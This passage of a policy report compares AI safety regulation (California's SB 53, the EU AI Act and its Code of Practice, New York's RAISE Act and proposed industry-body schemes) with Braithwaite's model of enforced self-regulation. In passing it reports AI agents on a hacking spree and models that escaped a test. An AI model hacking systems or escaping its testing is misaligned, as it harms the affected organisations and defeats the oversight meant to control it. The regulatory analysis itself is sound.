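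Johnson asked OpenAI for comment on the day of the filing, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) carried no reply. OpenAI had said in August that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security in place, and that tighter controls on testing had come at "great cost and delays" to its research. Bonta accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety in a newsletter on 22 November, according to *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026). The case was then less than a week old, and its claims were still allegations.

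### Would companies write vague rules?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that writes its own rules can make them easy to satisfy. Braithwaite raised this objection himself and conceded that it had "no satisfactory answer." He expected companies to slip in provisions whose implications the regulator missed, since their lawyers would spend far more time on the text than any official could. But he suspected that simple rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complex rules for everyone, and thought only evidence could settle the question.

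To stop companies from avoiding liability by writing no rules, Braithwaite proposed punishing missing rules more severely than broken ones. SB 53 instead sets the same maximum penalty, $1 million, for developers that have no framework and developers that ignore theirs. Braithwaite's proposal also does not address companies that write a rule but fill it with qualifications.

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" for cyber capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently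 for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule it had written, and it published that interpretation with the release that depended on it.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but under Braithwaite's model a regulator could have sent the ambiguous passage back before it mattered. His claim that company-written rules would be precise, and so easy to enforce, depends on the regulator refusing imprecise ones. Without an approval step, the legal penalty encourages vagueness. The more exactly a developer says what it will do, the easier it is for the Attorney General to prove that it didn't, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to say less. SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't help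 much, because a vague promise is seldom false.

Publicity may offset some of this. A framework full of escape clauses looks bad, and developers want customers and governments to trust them. They also have to write something under each of the ten topics, which would have exposed a company that left out internal use. Neither pressure seems strong enough to make a company commit to a costly safeguard it would rather keep optional.

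### Three million dollars

If the Midas Project were right about all three releases, and a court imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. That is 0.6% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer under the act, and would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to hold back a major model.

Braithwaite's example of a penalty that did matter was the one Allied Chemical faced after unlawfully releasing the insecticide Kepone into Virginia's James River. Kepone earned the company only $600,000 a year, and the pollution eventually cost it almost $30 million, or about fifty years of profit from Kepone. He thought the company would certainly have fixed the problem if a compliance group had told top management about the violations and threatened to report them. The chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal broke.

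The comparison makes the older law look a little tougher than it was, because the $30 million included legal fees, settlements and voluntary efforts to make amends as well as fines. It also followed environmental damage, and a developer whose model caused comparable harm would face lawsuits as well as any penalty under SB 53. But Allied's managers had reason to fear the whole $30 million, and they would have feared it only if they had known about the problem. A missing assessment is the kind of breach that leaves managers uninformed, and the penalty for it under SB 53 may be very small.

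The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the act does not define. A court might count each release, each missing assessment or each day. The oil-spill penalty ran by the day, so departing from a plan for a full year could cost about $1.8 million in 1982 dollars. If SB 53 allowed only one violation per release, its cap would be lower than that even before adjusting for inflation. Raising the cap would be simple, but a higher penalty would also give developers more reason to write vague frameworks, so it would work best if the frameworks also needed some form of approval.

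### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that these objections judge the act by the wrong purpose. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, and a dozen co-authors present it as a way to generate evidence. Legislators who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies some means of checking. Later laws can then draw on what officials learn. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers OpenAI.)

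This is a good answer to the complaint about minimum standards. Braithwaite could suggest that a legislature require mining deaths to be halved because the government already counted them. Nobody has a comparable annual rate for AI catastrophes, and a legislature that wrote detailed thresholds in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong ones.

The argument that SB 53 exists to produce evidence is a poor answer to the dispute over OpenAI's framework. If that is its purpose, a missing assessment of loss of control is a more serious failure than it would be under a law meant to impose particular safeguards, especially from a company whose models had just escaped a test. Verification was weak in the July case as well. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it, and the Attorney General had to fight for details of the other incidents. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California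 needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents and needs more capacity to evaluate models.

The incidents changed OpenAI's position on SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to go further and require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, with stronger cybersecurity throughout. These requirements would be substantive minimum standards of the kind Braithwaite wanted, and they would bind every large developer regardless of what its framework contained. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested that the requirements might also protect OpenAI from newer competitors less able to afford them, though he thought they might still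 be needed. The act's $500 million revenue threshold would spare most start-ups if the legislature kept it for the new duties.

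## Adding outside approval or supervision

Under SB 53 a company chooses its own rules, and the state can punish it only for breaking them. An outsider could deal with a weak framework before it takes effect, by refusing to approve it, or afterwards, by supervising the company and demanding changes. Braithwaite wanted a regulator to do both. The European Union has a regulator that can do the second, which brings its law closer to his model than California's. (The comparisons with his model here are the report's own.)

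### Europe has a supervisor but no approval

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most of them have chosen to show that they comply by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed it and Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

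A signatory writes a safety framework and confirms it through its own internal procedures, so confirmation is not outside approval. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office may therefore have only about a week to read a new framework before the release. A detailed report on the model is due by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the Office already has an interim version and thinks the company is acting in good faith.

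The Code's minimum standards are firmer than California's. For each major risk, a developer must set measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer still decides what counts as acceptable, but it has less room to leave things out. OpenAI's California framework, for example, has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The Code requires tiers for four listed risks, including harmful manipulation, and allows a substitute only for other risks. If OpenAI relies on the same text in Europe, the AI Office can cite a specific requirement that California's Attorney General can't.

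The Code also describes something like a compliance group. A company can satisfy this part by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk, putting an executive with no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring it, and having internal auditors report to the board. Management must give these people enough staff, money and computing power. They don't have to tell the Office when management overrules them, but the company must explain in its report how it decided to proceed.

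Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek changes. But it has no express power to send a framework back, and the powers over a poor framework are less clear than those over a dangerous model. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives of foreign companies. The list omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can require safeguards if its own evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

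Fines partly fill the gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to a model can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Signing the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act, but the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promises in its *General FAQ* to focus enforcement against companies that follow the Code on whether they keep to it.

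One procedure in Article 93 resembles Braithwaite's approval. If a company in a formal dialogue with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding. The company's own promise then becomes law for that company because an official has accepted it. However, Braithwaite wanted approval before a company operated under its rules, while the Commission would normally reach this point only after it had become concerned about something.

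The Office has started gently. Its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters on 11 September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Three or four months is too short to tell whether these powers will change what companies write.

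### American laws and drafts

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies to developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful". New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one in S.B. 315, which it approved in 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An outside evaluator can find that a developer has ignored its framework or missed a danger, but this does not give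 the evaluator power to reject the framework.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft in June 2026 that would adopt these three states' approach at the federal level, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Braithwaite's model, by contrast, an agency could reject a company's rules as too lax without showing that a disaster was close.

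The White House considered going further after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. A senior adviser spoke of releasing such models only once they had been "proven safe". But the executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access, CSIS reports. Mandatory review of this kind would have differed from the approval Braithwaite proposed, because officials would have judged each model rather than the company's rules.

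### Three designs for a supervisor

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, the Harvard law student Mark Thomas (2026) proposes a system modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities dealers under the supervision of the SEC. Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry body, probably the existing Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The body would write common safety rules, subject to the agency's approval, and could fine a company, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, bar the company from the industry. The agency could take action itself if the body failed to do so.

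Thomas's main reason is competition, which Anthropic also blamed when it dropped its promise to pause. Compulsory membership would hold a careful developer's rivals to the same rules. The industry body could also use the companies' expertise, pay its staff market wages out of members' fees and change its rules faster than Congress could.

Braithwaite had already used inspection figures from FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, to show what self-regulation could achieve. But common rules written by an industry are closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite called coregulation than to enforced self-regulation. They fit each company somewhat less closely, but they can stop one developer from undercutting another. An industry body may also help companies warn each other. Braithwaite describes two drug companies that tested a competitor's product, MER/29, and found it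 dangerous. There was no industry body to tell, so they told only the manufacturer, which ignored them. AI developers can also test each other's released models, and a body with the power to act on their warnings would be useful.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball hoped that specialised bodies could set better standards than an agency or a series of court cases, and that the protection would give developers a reason to accept them. If the government withdrew a body's authorisation, all its members could lose their protection, so each would have a reason to want the others to comply. Thomas objects that this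 pressure would be weak in a body with few members. A larger problem is that a developer that thinks it can withstand the lawsuits need not join.

*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, focuses more on how specific the requirements should be than on who supervises. Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and that a regulator closely watch how each developer applies them. The regulator would build up its expertise, and the requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged. They argue that the risks are poorly understood, safety methods are immature and developers are best placed to improve them. Detailed rules written now could soon be out of date and encourage box-ticking.

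A principles-based approach seems to fit Braithwaite's model best, because a developer's framework could supply the detail that the principles lack. But without some form of approval, the approach would run into the problem he found in accounting, because "safe and secure" is about as easy to argue over as "true and fair".

### What approval would cost

Braithwaite expected critics to object to the cost of approving thousands of sets of rules, and he replied with figures from the mines. Once the system was established, officials could approve most plans in a couple of person-days, although innovative ones might take up to thirty. About 90% of dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in.

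There are far fewer AI frameworks. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code say they assumed it would apply to between five and fifteen providers. At thirty person-days each, fifteen frameworks would take 450 person-days, or about a year's work for two officials. If each framework took ten times as much work as an innovative mine plan, the job would need about twenty officials, which any government that takes the risk seriously can afford.

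But the low figure for mines depended on routine. The agency had detailed standards and years of experience with roofs that had held or fallen. AI regulators have nothing like this, so nearly every framework would be an innovative plan, and officials might review it for the full thirty days and still not know whether it would work. Braithwaite knew that approval mattered most in unusual cases. He expected officials to approve a standard flight from New York to London with little scrutiny, but hoped they would study one from Auckland to Antarctica carefully. He thought a failure to do so was partly responsible for the crash of an Air New Zealand plane in Antarctica with 257 people aboard.

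Delay may be a bigger problem than staff time. Braithwaite wanted the public to comment on draft rules, but he cited evidence from nuclear power that outside participation can slow approval. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside group had full standing. An AI framework would be obsolete after a 29-month wait. FINRA has a partial solution, in which minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, while major revisions need approval first. An AI regulator could do the same, as long as it treated dropping a safeguard as a major revision. Approving the framework rather than every model released under it would also reduce delay.

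### Capture and delegation

A regulator that negotiates separately with each company may become too friendly with it. Braithwaite thought local participation could sometimes prevent this, as it had when miners protested against roof plans. For other risks, such as coal dust, he wanted fixed national limits because he thought the danger of cosy agreements was too great.

Catastrophic AI risk looks more like his second category. An engineered pandemic would not be confined to people who live near a developer's offices, so no group of neighbours exists to object to a lax framework. The case for different rules for each company is also weaker than in mining, where rock varies from mine to mine, because the harm from a biological weapon does not depend on which company's model helped to make it. The law could sensibly set the level of danger that no developer may exceed and leave each developer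 to propose its own tests and safeguards.

That division is hard to achieve while developers supply most of the definitions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that developers need not disclose how they chose what "safe" means or when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. A regulator could then at least see when one developer had chosen a much weaker test than the rest.

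An industry body would be more exposed to capture. FINRA has over 3,000 members, while an AI equivalent might have a dozen, each powerful and each with a seat on the board. Thomas proposes strong independent directors and whistleblower protections, and notes that officials could watch a dozen companies more easily. He also argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would be more open. That's true, but board seats would also give companies a vote on the rules, which lobbying usually does not.

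The legal objection that legislatures should not delegate lawmaking to private firms also applies more strongly to an industry body than to a single company. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let coal producers set prices, wages and working hours. According to a legal commentary that Braithwaite cites, much of the hostility to such laws came from concern that companies would be regulated by their competitors. A company that writes rules only for itself doesn't raise that concern. Courts have also accepted private rules where the government kept final authority, and in 1980 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision upholding the securities dealers' system. Thomas would therefore give the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties. On this view, approval makes enforcement legally more secure because an official has adopted the rules the company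 must obey.

### Could officials judge a framework?

A regulator with the time and legal power to approve frameworks might still not know enough to do it well. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This shortage is at least partly a choice. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They also wanted faster hiring and higher pay, and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had used both to recruit experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

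Officials can also review a developer's framework without knowing more than the developer does about its model. They can ask the developer to justify a threshold, notice that a rival tests for something it has left out, and reject a promise that no one could check. A regulator with unredacted frameworks from every major developer can make comparisons that the developers can't make themselves. Such a review would not catch a subtle technical mistake that all the developers shared.

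If officials approve such a mistake, approval could make it worse by discouraging companies from looking for something better and giving them an excuse after an accident. The EU Code includes safeguards against both effects. Developers must assess their frameworks at least once a year and keep them state of the art, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the law. An approval system could do the same by having approvals expire and leaving companies open to lawsuits. Ball's plan is more vulnerable to these effects because it rewards certification with legal protection.

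### Promises and inspections

Companies may also respond to binding rules by promising less. Outside approval would counter the vagueness that SB 53 encourages, but only if companies cannot opt out. In Europe a developer can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, although it is still subject to the Act and can expect more requests for information. The strict default rules that Ayres and Braithwaite suggested would make refusal less attractive.

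Research on pollution suggests that merely having to write a plan can change what a company does. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had passed laws that required plants to plan how to reduce pollution but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at plants with and without this requirement, and found that the planning laws cut releases by about 30%. The effect was measurable for up to six years after a state adopted its law. This is encouraging for laws like SB 53, but preventing pollution often saves a plant money on materials and waste, whereas delaying a model costs a developer money.

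In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies keep voluntary promises to police themselves. They followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Those that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. They were significantly less likely to do so if they had poor compliance records.

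Neither study tested approval, and both concerned harms that regulators could measure in pounds or check against a permit. Still, Short and Toffel's results suggest that a government with a limited budget should not spend all of it on reading frameworks. If it approved them carefully but seldom visited the companies, it would neglect the part of Braithwaite's model that has better evidence. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers' offices, which would be closer to the surveillance under which the facilities kept their promises.
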